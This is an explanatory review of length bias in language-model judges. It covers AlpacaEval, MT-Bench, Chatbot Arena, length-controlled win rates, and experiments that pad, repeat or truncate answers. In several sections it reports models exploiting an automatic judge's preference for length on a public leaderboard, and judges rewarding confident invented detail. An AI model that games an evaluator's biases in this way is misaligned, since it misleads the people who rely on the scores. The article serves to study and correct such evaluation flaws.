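# Length bias in language-model judges and length-controlled win rates

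## How judges score models and why answer length matters

Length bias in language-model judges is the tendency to favour the longer of two answers by more than its content justifies. A judge is a language model used to compare or score other models' answers. The use of such judges spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, because developers needed a cheap way to grade replies to open-ended requests. A request for a travel blog post, for example, has no answer key that a program could check, and human readers are slow and expensive. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks described below, 1,000 human comparisons cost $300 and take about ten hours, while the same number cost $13.60 and take 24 minutes with its original GPT-4 judge.

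In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out that multiple-choice exams such as MMLU barely distinguish a chat assistant from the base model it was trained from, although users strongly prefer the assistant. Claims about what assistant training achieves therefore depend heavily on human or machine judges, and a fault in the judges carries over into the claims.

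### One prompt, four kinds of model

A model's reply to a plain request, such as "Can you tell me some common types of renewable energy sources?", depends on its training.

A base model has learned only to predict text. This training doesn't teach it to answer questions, since in ordinary documents a question often leads to another question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four things base models tend to do with a prompt: repeat it, add further questions, supply surrounding context, or answer it in a way people find incoherent or unhelpful. Given the energy question, a base model might well continue with "What are the advantages of each?" and then write a school worksheet.

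Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues training the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. This teaches the model to answer instructions in the style of its examples. Many early instruction datasets contained short, plain responses, so a model trained on them might write "Solar energy, wind energy, hydropower" and stop. Training on examples from a polished chatbot leads to fuller replies.

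Preference tuning further trains the model to give answers that people, or other models, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would choose, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher rewards, often with an algorithm called PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A preference-tuned model would probably answer the energy question with a friendly opening sentence, a numbered list with a line or two on each source, and a closing summary. Lin and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and similar systems often write lists, and presume that the human feedback used to train their reward models is the cause.

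A lightly tuned model comes to behave like an assistant with much less. One method is URIAL, proposed by Lin and colleagues, which puts a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the user's request and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt contains general rules for an assistant and three example answers. One of these is a hand-written reply to the energy question in the list-and-summary style, so a base model using URIAL will tend to answer other questions in that style too. Other methods are to adjust the model's choice of words with a few hand-written rules as it writes, or to fine-tune it on about a thousand examples, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2023 with LIMA.

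### AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

AlpacaEval, which a group at Stanford released in May 2023, compares answers in pairs. The evaluated model first answers 805 fixed instructions, which the makers took from five earlier datasets. Most are short: EvalScope's *alpaca eval*, a page of documentation for an evaluation toolkit, gives a mean of 165 characters. Another model, the baseline, has answered the same instructions in advance, and everyone who runs the benchmark uses those stored answers. For each instruction a program shows the judge the two answers in random order, because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. The judge returns a probability that the evaluated model's answer is the better one. The average over all 805 instructions is the raw win rate:

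raw win rate (m, b) = 100 × average over x of f(z_m, z_b, x)

Here x is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the answers of the evaluated model m and the baseline b, and f is the judge's probability of preferring z_m. If the probabilities on three instructions are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the raw win rate is their average, 50%. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and if two models swap roles, the new score is 100% minus the original score.

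The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model, as its baseline, and its GPT-4 judge simply chose one of the two answers. On 3 January 2024 the maintainers, who wanted a harder baseline, moved to version 2.0, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. The judge now produces a single token naming its choice, and the score uses the probability it assigned to each option, so it reflects how close the decision was. GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% against text-davinci-003, but *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports a raw win rate of 23.6% for the same model under version 2.0. A win rate depends on the baseline and the judge, so figures from the two versions are not directly comparable.

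The AlpacaEval leaderboard is now mostly of historical interest. It last changed in December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary page. The method is still in use, but sometimes without the length correction. EvalScope, for example, offers only the raw win rate.

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores each model's answers without comparing them to a baseline. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. One question asks for an engaging travel post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10, and the model's result is the mean of its 160 scores. This method scales better than comparing models in pairs, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while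 the number of single scores grows only in proportion. Zheng and colleagues expected drawbacks, since a single score may miss small differences between answers and may shift more than a comparison would when the judge model changes.

Chatbot Arena, a public website that started in 2023, ranks models by its users' votes. A visitor types any prompt, reads the answers of two anonymous models side by side, and votes before seeing the models' names (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The visitor can choose either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and calculates the chance of a win from the difference in strengths. If the strengths are s_A and s_B, the probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)), which is one half when they are equal. The Arena had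 about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the count at over 3 million. Voters' standards can change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) followed votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, which is some reason to trust comparisons over absolute grades, at least when people are the judges.

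Dubois and colleagues treat the Arena as a "silver standard", the best large body of human verdicts available, and AlpacaEval as a cheap approximation to it. Whether the Arena is a fair standard for answers of different lengths depends on what its voters think of long answers.

### Why a longer answer may win

AlpacaEval's documentation includes an example verdict from a version of the judge that explains its choices. Given the instruction "How did US states get their names?", the judge chose GPT-4 Turbo's answer over GPT-4's. It described GPT-4 Turbo's answer as more detailed and structured, with bold headings and a wider range of examples, and GPT-4's as accurate but less comprehensive. The explanation alone does not show whether this was a sound judgement or a bias towards longer answers.

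A judge may pick the longer answer because it contains more useful information. Someone who asks where state names come from may well want the extra examples, in which case the fuller answer is the correct choice.

People may also simply prefer longer answers, even when the extra text does little for them. If so, a judge that shares this preference predicts their votes correctly. AlpacaEval's developers found similar preferences in their human annotators, which is roughly why they did not control for length at first. They were unsure how to interpret this finding, and their documentation suggests that it may reflect how they collected the annotations, from 16 paid crowd-workers, rather than what people generally prefer. The case for leaving length uncontrolled also weakened once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard because, as Dubois and colleagues recount, models could then exploit the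 judge's preferences in ways that human readers would probably not have rewarded.

A judge may also favour an answer just because it is longer, when neither its content nor readers' preferences justify the choice. Zheng and colleagues define this verbosity bias as favouring longer responses even when they are less clear, less accurate or of lower quality than shorter ones.

A *length preference is* any tendency to choose the longer answer, whether or not the extra text is useful. *Length bias* is the part of that preference that better content does not justify. The share of comparisons that the longer answer wins measures only the preference. A judge could pick the longer answer 70% of the time without bias if the longer answer were better that often.

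Under the definition above, a preference for padding counts as length bias in people as well as in machines. But if the goal is only to forecast human votes, a judge that shares this preference makes no mistake. Published measures differ in whether they use human preference as the baseline. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, reports each judge's preference for longer answers relative to that of human annotators, so a judge that favours length exactly as much as they do would score zero. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) instead subtracts the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter from its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer. A judge that is right 80% of the time when the longer answer is better and 60% of the time when the shorter one is better would have a length bias of 20 points. This measure is closer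 to the idea of unjustified preference, but it needs labels for which answer is better, and if people supplied those labels, the labels may already reflect their preference for length.

Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent length bias by including an instruction in their prompt for comparing two answers: "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." In the same prompt, they ask the judge to consider depth and level of detail, which usually take more words. Their prompt for scoring a single answer includes those criteria but not the instruction about length.

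### Why this matters for base and tuned models

A judge's length bias has little effect when two models write answers of similar length. It matters more when comparing a base model with a tuned one, because tuning changes the length of a model's answers as well as their content.

Zheng and colleagues give an example of this. They asked LLaMA-13B, a base model, and Vicuna-13B, which they had tuned from it on chatbot conversations, what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA's examples were three short, nearly identical lines about increasing the money supply. Vicuna's were a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer, and few readers would disagree. But GPT-4 also called that answer accurate, although it says the purchases may raise mortgage rates, when the textbook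 effect is to lower them. The verdict alone does not show how much the answer's length, its usefulness and the mistaken credit for accuracy each counted.

Lin and colleagues compared the next word that a tuned model chose with the word its base model would have ranked highest, and found that the two differ mostly on stylistic words. Some of these words introduce new text, as when "Here" leads into a list or "Remember" into a closing reminder. A list adds both information and length. They also measured the average answer length of systems built from the base model Llama-2-7B. The base model averaged 87 words with plain example answers in its prompt, 162 with only a simple template, and 200 with URIAL. Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned model, averaged 185 words, and the preference-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat averaged 247. More training therefore did not always produce longer answers, and a base model's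 long answer may be the result of repetition or invented follow-up questions. Length can therefore help a tuned model in one comparison and a base model in another.

If the people or models who supplied the preference pairs favored long answers, preference tuning will teach the model to write long answers, and a judge with the same preference will give it higher scores. Part of the measured improvement would then come from this shared preference for length.

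Suppose a tuned model has a raw win rate of 25% against some baseline and its base model has 5%. The 20-point gap reflects both better content and the judge's response to length, and anywhere from very little to all of it might remain at equal length. Subtracting everything associated with length would remove too much, because a reply that gives the three examples the user asked for has to be longer than one that gives none, and those extra words are part of what tuning achieved. Since March 2024, AlpacaEval has also reported a length-controlled win rate, a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The question is how much of the measured advantage of instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models over base or lightly tuned ones remains under such a control, and how far the control can be trusted.

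## What existing comparisons show about judges, people and length

The simplest way to look for a length preference is to check how often the longer answer won, using answers as the models wrote them. Any benchmark that keeps its answers and verdicts already has the data. Researchers summarise such verdicts in three ways, and the same verdicts can look worrying or harmless depending on which summary they use.

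### Three measures

The simplest measure of length preference is the share of pairs in which the longer answer wins. A share of 50% means no preference either way. Some researchers report the difference between the longer and shorter answers' shares, so 55% against 45% becomes 10 percentage points.

Another measure is the Pearson correlation, over all pairs, between the length difference (answer A's length minus answer B's) and the verdict (+1 if A wins, −1 if B wins). It ranges from −1 to 1, and pairs with a large difference in length affect it more.

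The third is the accuracy gap from the previous section, which is the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter.

Here are six invented pairs:

| Pair | Words in A | Words in B | Better answer | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | A | A |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | B | B |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | A | A |
| 4 | 100 | 150 | B | B |
| 5 | 150 | 100 | B | A |
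| 6 | 100 | 150 | A | A |

The longer answer wins five of the six pairs (83%), all but the last. For the correlation, the products of each length difference and its verdict sum to 300. The squared length differences sum to 30,000, and the squared deviations of the verdicts from their mean sum to 5.33. Since the length differences average zero, the correlation is 300 / √(30,000 × 5.33) = 0.75. The judge is right on all four pairs where the better answer is longer and on one of the two where it is shorter, so the accuracy gap is 100 − 50 = 50 points.

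Now suppose a flawless judge rates the same pairs, and only its verdict on pair 5 differs. The longer answer still wins 67% of the time and the correlation is still 0.47, although this judge is unbiased, because the longer answer in this set is usually better. The accuracy gap falls to zero, but this measure can also mislead. If the pairs in which the shorter answer is better happen to be closer calls, an unbiased judge will make more mistakes on them and appear to favour length.

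### People favour longer answers too

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 judge and native speakers of ten Indian languages compare the same 21,690 pairs of answers, with three people voting on each pair. The answers came from 30 models, and the questions covered health, local culture and finance, such as the difference between a debit card and a credit card.

GPT-4 and the people both slightly preferred the longer answer, and the preference grew with the difference in length up to 100 words. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and the human majority did so slightly more often. Beyond that, the preference weakened. Watts and colleagues suspect that many of the very long answers contained gibberish, because the models often wrote these languages badly.

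GPT-4 was therefore no more drawn to length than people were. The comparison is a little uneven because GPT-4 declared fewer ties. When annotators had found invented facts in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. Watts and colleagues read through examples by hand and found that people liked friendly, well-formatted answers that explained things with examples. Answers like these tend to be longer, so some of the human preference for length may be a preference for these qualities.

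*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers spoken conversation. People and three judge models compared replies from ten speech systems and from human speakers. Length here means duration in seconds.

| Who compared the replies | Chose the longer reply | 95% interval | Longer minus shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 53.6–59.3% | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 55.2–59.0% | 14.2 points |
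| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 50.1–53.9% | 4.1 points |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 56.7–60.6% | 17.3 points |

Du and colleagues conclude that judges overvalue long replies more than people do, citing 17.3 against 12.9, but the 17.3 is for Qwen-Omni-Turbo alone, and its interval overlaps widely with the human one. Only Gemini differs from people by more than chance would readily explain (about 2.6 standard errors if the samples are independent), and length affects its verdicts less than theirs. Gemini also agreed best with people overall, so a judge can predict human verdicts fairly well without fully sharing people's preference for length. The judges may not have heard the same pairs as the people, which makes small differences between the rows even less reliable.

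In the same benchmark, very short replies scored badly, but extra length beyond a certain minimum improved scores little. *PARIKSHA* reports a similar pattern, in which preference rises with length and then falls. A Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can understate a preference of this shape.

### Length or information

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tries to separate a preference for length from a preference for information in judges that compare answers to questions about a picture. The researchers first asked GPT-4o, without showing it the picture, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning more helpful, relevant and detailed. They then split the pairs by whether human annotators had preferred the answer GPT-4o chose.

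As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of the other pairs, a gap of 59.0 points. When the researchers split the pairs by length instead, the gap was 32.9 points. In a version of the test they built with answers of nearly equal length, the gap for informativeness was still 44.6 points.

One of their examples is a question asking for the name of a park. The picture doesn't show the name, and one answer correctly made no claim about it. The judge preferred the other answer, which gave a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly answered that the picture did not give the name.

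GPT-4o labeled which answers were informative, so some of its gap may come from agreeing with its own labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because other judges behaved similarly. When answers were nearly equal in length, the gap was 40.2 points for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B and 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If this carries over to text, a judge could still reward confident but false detail when comparing answers of equal length. The study can't show whether length influences judges more than people, because it defines the better answer as the one people chose, which sets people's gap to zero.

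### An audit of 21 judges in 2026

A much larger audit found almost no relation between length and verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The length test used 2,391 MT-Bench answer pairs with expert verdicts, shown to each judge in both orders. The correlation between length difference and verdict ranged from 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini.

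Norman and colleagues infer that judges' sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over two generations of models. They recommend that people who validate judges with a standard comparison prompt no longer emphasize this bias. They caution that they used a single prompt and a single measure and suppressed the judges' reasoning, and that the result "should not be interpreted as a universal claim that verbosity bias is solved".

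The numbers are hard to accept even for this one setting. *PROMETHEUS* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) lists the sources of the human-judged answers in MT-Bench as LLaMA, Alpaca, Vicuna, ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4, which range from a base model to the strongest assistants of early 2023. In the Federal Reserve example above, LLaMA wrote three short lines and Vicuna wrote three paragraphs. If the stronger models generally wrote more, even a flawless judge would show a clearly positive correlation, as in the invented example. A correlation near zero would mean either that length and quality were unrelated in these pairs, or that the judges favoured shorter answers just enough to cancel the relation.

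The expert verdicts provide a check. On pairs where the experts named a winner, 20 of the 21 judges agreed with them more than 80% of the time, and the other, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed 78.8% of the time. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of pairs, the correlation between its verdicts and theirs is roughly 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. If its disagreements are unrelated to length, its own correlation with length should be about 0.7 times theirs. So if the experts' verdicts had a correlation of 0.3 with length, the judge's should be about 0.21, which is about twenty times the highest value in the audit. Norman and colleagues do not report the experts' correlation with length, which would be the most useful figure here.

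This check is only approximate. Disagreements may well depend on length, and the 80% figure overstates agreement because it leaves out ties. When Kim and colleagues included ties, GPT-4 matched 63.9% of the human verdicts on MT-Bench, against 34.3% for random guessing. Norman and colleagues also report values of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench.

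The correlations are also smaller than I would expect given sampling error. If the true correlation were zero, the measured correlation across 2,391 pairs would typically be about 0.02 above or below zero. Yet 18 of the 21 values are below 0.005. The judges rated the same pairs, so their errors are not independent, but I would still expect more scatter.

One possible cause is how the calculation handled the two answer orders. When the answers swap places, a consistent judge's choice moves to the other position, so the length difference has to change sign too. If the program didn't change the sign, the two runs would cancel out, and the correlation would be close to zero for any consistent judge, however often it chose the longer answer. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, which would let anyone recalculate the correlations.

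The older models in the audit are hard to reconcile with the explanation that judges have improved. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a correlation of 0.0031, almost the same as the 0.0032 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GPT-4o is also the judge with the 32.9-point accuracy gap on picture questions. The two results come from different tasks and measures, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they make a steady decline in length bias between generations harder to believe.

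Norman and colleagues contrast their correlations with figures from 2023, which attribute 20–40% of the variance to style and length. A correlation has to be squared to give a share of variance, so a correlation of 0.0103 corresponds to about 0.01%. A drop from 20% to 0.01% would be about two-thousandfold, which seems more likely to reflect a difference in measurement than a change in the judges. Until someone recalculates the correlations and adds the one for the human labels, the audit is weak evidence that length has stopped mattering.

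### Holding length or the writer constant

All of the comparisons above share the problem that better models may also write more. Some researchers address this directly by rewriting an answer at a different length, and others have tried to design data that avoids the problem.

Kim and colleagues tried to keep response length uniform across scores when they trained Prometheus, an open judge model that scores one answer at a time from 1 to 5. If the high-scoring examples had been longer, Prometheus could have learned to use length as a shortcut. GPT-4 wrote the training material, which included 20,000 instructions with five responses each, one for every score. On 45 test items, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, about the same as GPT-4's 0.882. Balancing the training data for length therefore didn't prevent close agreement with people. But this agreement doesn't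 show whether length affects Prometheus's scores, since the people may have rewarded length too. A direct test would check whether its scores rise with length among answers of equal quality.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) instead used a single model, GPT-4o, to write every response. They gave it difficult questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each, and kept only the questions that had both correct and incorrect responses. The final set has 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because the same model wrote both responses, the judge can't favour a stronger model that also happens to be wordier. Tan and colleagues labelled the pairs by correctness rather than human preference, partly because people facing hard problems may pick a response that merely looks plausible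 or is longer.

Responses from the same writer can still differ in length. GPT-4o might ramble when it can't solve a problem, or write more when it works through one carefully. But because the correct answers are known, a judge's overall accuracy is enough to put an upper limit on the accuracy gap. If the correct response is the longer one in half of the pairs, the gap is largest when all of the judge's mistakes fall in the other half, where the correct response is shorter. The gap then equals twice the judge's error rate.

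Norman and colleagues also ran their 21 judges on JudgeBench, but did not test for length bias there. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96.4% of pairs, so its gap could be at most 7.2 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, at 95.6%, the limit is 8.8 points. GPT-4o was right on only 66.7%, so its gap could be as large as 66.6 points, a limit too high to tell us more than very little about its bias. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because Tan and colleagues had selected questions on which it was inconsistent.

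I find this better evidence of progress than the near-zero correlations on MT-Bench. The best judges of early 2026 can't be choosing by length very often when one response is right and the other wrong, unless the correct responses in JudgeBench are mostly the longer ones. For an open-ended request such as a travel blog post, both answers may be acceptable, and a judge that is very accurate on mathematics could still choose between them by length.

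## Experiments that change an answer's length

A more direct way to test for length bias is to lengthen or shorten an answer, keep its content the same as far as possible, and see whether the verdict changes. The judge compares the edited answer with the original or with the same competing answer as before, so a changed verdict can't be explained by the fact that better models may also write more. However, it is hard to add words without adding anything else.

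### Repeating the same content

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues took 23 model answers from MT-Bench that contained a numbered list and asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding new information. They put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made each point twice. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer above the original answer.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23), while GPT-4 failed on 8.7% (2 of 23). The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so they were not picking winners at random. With only 23 answers, the rates are imprecise (the 95% interval for GPT-4 is about 1% to 28%), but the gap between GPT-4 and the other two is far too large to be chance. A judge passed whether it declared a tie or preferred the original, so the failure rate doesn't show whether GPT-4 disliked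 the padding or ignored it.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a cruder version of the test in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They repeated GPT-4's answer three times and had GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval 2.0 judge, compare the result with GPT-4's normal answer. The tripled answers won less than half the time. Llama 3 70B gave similar verdicts as the judge, but the much smaller Llama 3 8B gave the tripled answers a markedly higher win rate. Rewarding plain repetition therefore looks like a fault of weaker judges that GPT-4 Turbo mostly doesn't have.

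### Longer answers that contain more

GPT-4 Turbo still favours long answers in other conditions, and Hu and colleagues offer an explanation. They split the quality that a judge e sees in an answer z to an instruction x into two parts:

Q_e(z|x) ∝ D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)

D is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and not on length. H is information mass, or how much information the answer contains, and it tends to grow with length. On this account, a longer answer wins because it contains more information, provided the extra text doesn't make it less desirable.

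To vary desirability, they asked GPT-4 for answers to the AlpacaEval instructions that were biased, self-contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated trivia, while keeping information mass close to that of its normal answers. All of these lost clearly to the normal answers, while answers written to be especially relevant or logical won more than half the time. To vary information mass, they asked GPT-4 to be concise or detailed. They also wrote a "Quality Enhancement" prompt for richly detailed answers that are relevant and logical throughout. Twenty-five people who work with language models compared the same answers, with five assigned to each batch.

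| What the prompt asked GPT-4 for | Win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 15.96% | 10.81% |
| Detailed answers | 65.83% | 61.61% |
| Quality Enhancement | 70.16% | 66.70% |

The baseline is GPT-4 without any of these prompts, so GPT-4's win rate starts at 50%, and the Quality Enhancement prompt raised it to 70.16%. The same prompt raised GPT-3.5 from 15.47% to 29.89% and Llama 3 70B from 34.32% to 56.50%. A few sentences of instruction can therefore raise a raw win rate by 14 to 22 points without further training. Most of GPT-4's gain seems to come from the request for detail, which by itself added 15.8 of the 20.2 points.

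People reacted to detail about as strongly as the judge did. Going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 49.9 points with the judge and by 50.8 with people. This fits the finding from Indian languages in the previous section, where GPT-4 favored length no more than native speakers did. The result is evidence against the idea that the judge prefers length much more than people do, but the preference may still be unjustified, since people may like padding too.

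The argument that judges favor information over length rests on comparing copied answers with detailed ones. Detailed answers win, and they add both length and information, whereas answers made of three copies of a text lose despite being three times as long, with no added information. Hu and colleagues measure the information using entropy.

They calculate it with von Neumann's formula, following earlier work on matrix entropy. In that method a language model turns each token of the answer into a vector, and a matrix summarises how widely these vectors spread over different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the matrix, scaled to add up to 1, the entropy is

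H = −Σ λ_i log λ_i

The entropy is zero if all the vectors point the same way and log 4 (about 1.39) if they spread evenly over four directions. A second copy of a text mostly adds vectors in directions that the first copy already covers, so the entropy hardly changes.

This is a measure of variety, and variety is not the same as useful information. The judge in the earlier picture test preferred an answer with an invented park name, and an invented name could add as much entropy as a real one. Entropy also rises closely with length, as Hu and colleagues found when GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval instructions within five set word ranges:

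| Average words | Average entropy per answer | Win rate against GPT-4's normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

In the first four rows, word count, entropy and win rate all rise, so length explains the win rate as well as entropy does. In the last row, word count and entropy still rise but the win rate falls. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of desirability, for instance because very long answers are less consistent. That is plausible, but they have no measure of desirability apart from the verdicts, and without one the formula fits a fall in win rate as easily as a rise.

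The copied answers are better evidence because it is clear without an entropy measure that a copy adds nothing. But an answer pasted three times is also visibly broken. A judge could slightly favor length but strongly penalize broken answers, and so reject the copies while still rewarding padding that reads well. The experiment rules out a judge that scores answers almost entirely by word count.

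An experiment on debates has the same limitation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), language models instructed to use 100, 200 or 300 words argued for opposing answers to a question, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the debates. The debaters' Elo ratings, which rise with wins, went up with the word limit. The researchers interpreted this as the judge preferring longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones. But a longer argument also has room for more evidence, so the ratings alone can't show that the judge was rewarding length itself.

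### Filler and missing content

Padding that reads normally and adds no facts would close this gap. Soumik (2026) tried to produce it in *Judging the Judges* and ran five judges on the result between April and June 2025. He wrote 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer to each, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178 words, that was meant to elaborate without adding factual content. Neither version should be better, so the right verdict is a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge that always picks the longer answer scores +1 and one without a preference scores 0.

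For another 25 questions, Soumik cut full answers, which averaged 485 words, to about 40% of their length, ending each at a sentence boundary. Here the longer answer is more complete, so a good judge should choose it.

The table gives the expansion score under three prompts: a minimal prompt, one that requires step-by-step analysis, and a "combined" prompt that adds a five-part scoring guide and a request for the verdict in both answer orders. The last column gives the share of full answers that each judge preferred to the cut ones under the minimal prompt.

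| Judge | Minimal | Step by step | Combined | Full answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

Under the minimal prompt, the Gemini and Llama judges favoured the padded answers, Claude leaned towards the shorter ones, and GPT-4o favoured neither. Soumik infers that the Gemini and Llama judges have a classical length bias, and that Claude and GPT-4o respond more to quality.

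The first half of this inference is better supported than the second. With 50 pairs, chance can easily move a score by about 0.14 if few verdicts are ties. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama are about three times that far from zero. Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could be due to chance. Claude's preference for brevity also disappeared when the prompt asked for more analysis, and under the combined prompt all five judges favoured the longer answer. The scoring guide in that prompt includes completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have led the judges to reward elaboration. A judge's response to padding therefore depends on its instructions as well as on the model, and an audit with a single prompt can miss this.

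A judge that always picked the longer answer would get every truncated pair right, so high accuracy on these pairs doesn't show whether a judge rewards completeness or length. It does show that Claude and GPT-4o, which gave no extra credit for filler under the minimal prompt, don't simply ignore length or favour shorter answers everywhere.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, Gemini's "expansion" was shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored each verdict by which answer was longer. So in about a third of the data, a vote for the longer answer is a vote for the base answer rather than for padding.

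### Which answer gets the padding

Soumik's judges date from 2024 and 2025. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran a larger test on current judges, using 500 mathematics and science questions. The questions and answers come from CALM, a collection of bias tests for judges. For each question, GPT-4 Turbo had written two correct answers of roughly equal length, one clearer than the other, and had then padded the less clear one with relevant but redundant sentences.

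CALM pads only the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes padding still gives the correct verdict and looks unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues therefore used the same prompt to pad the better answer as well. Because judges are not perfectly consistent, they also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the number of verdicts that changed on repetition from the number that changed with padding. They called a judge biased only if the difference was clearly more than 5 verdicts in 100.

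All five language-model judges from 2026 (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash) were biased against padding when it was added to the better answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a judge from the original CALM study, rewarded it. GPT-3.5 had also failed on the repeated lists of 2023. Every judge was instructed not to let length influence its evaluation. This might have made the newer judges harsher on wordy answers, but the experiment can't show that because it didn't test any judge without the instruction.

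Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. One of them, Jev 1.13, kept nearly all its verdicts when the worse answer was padded but changed about 9% of them when the better answer was padded. A test that padded only the worse answer would have found almost no effect of length on this model.

Some readers will think a judge is right to mark down padding, since an answer that takes twice as many words to reach the same result is worse by most standards. Whether a padded answer is still better than an unclear rival is a matter of degree. Lukassen and colleagues assume that it is, but people have not checked this pair by pair. The change of direction is the more solid result, as an old judge rewarded padding in these tests and five new ones penalised it. A length correction that fits one judge may therefore be wrong for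 another, even in its sign.

The same weakness affects *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), in which Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues padded only the rejected answer in pairs where correctness can be checked. They ran the judge, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Its consistency score under padding was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it, and they conclude that reasoning makes a judge more robust to length.

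Their other results suggest that reasoning made the judge steadier in general but did little to reduce the effect of length in particular. When they instead inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter, the scores on the same two categories of question were 84.3% without reasoning and 92.8% with it. With padding, the scores were about 10 points lower without reasoning and 9 points lower with it. The comparison is rough because the two tests did not use exactly the same pairs, but it would fit Soumik's finding that step-by-step analysis did not reduce any judge's preference for the padded answers.

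### Padded pairs and natural pairs

By contrast, Norman and colleagues found near-zero correlations between length and verdict in natural MT-Bench pairs. The results differ partly because the two answers in a padded pair have nearly the same content, so a judge's slight preference for length can decide the verdict. In a natural pair, one answer is often plainly better, and length then has little effect.

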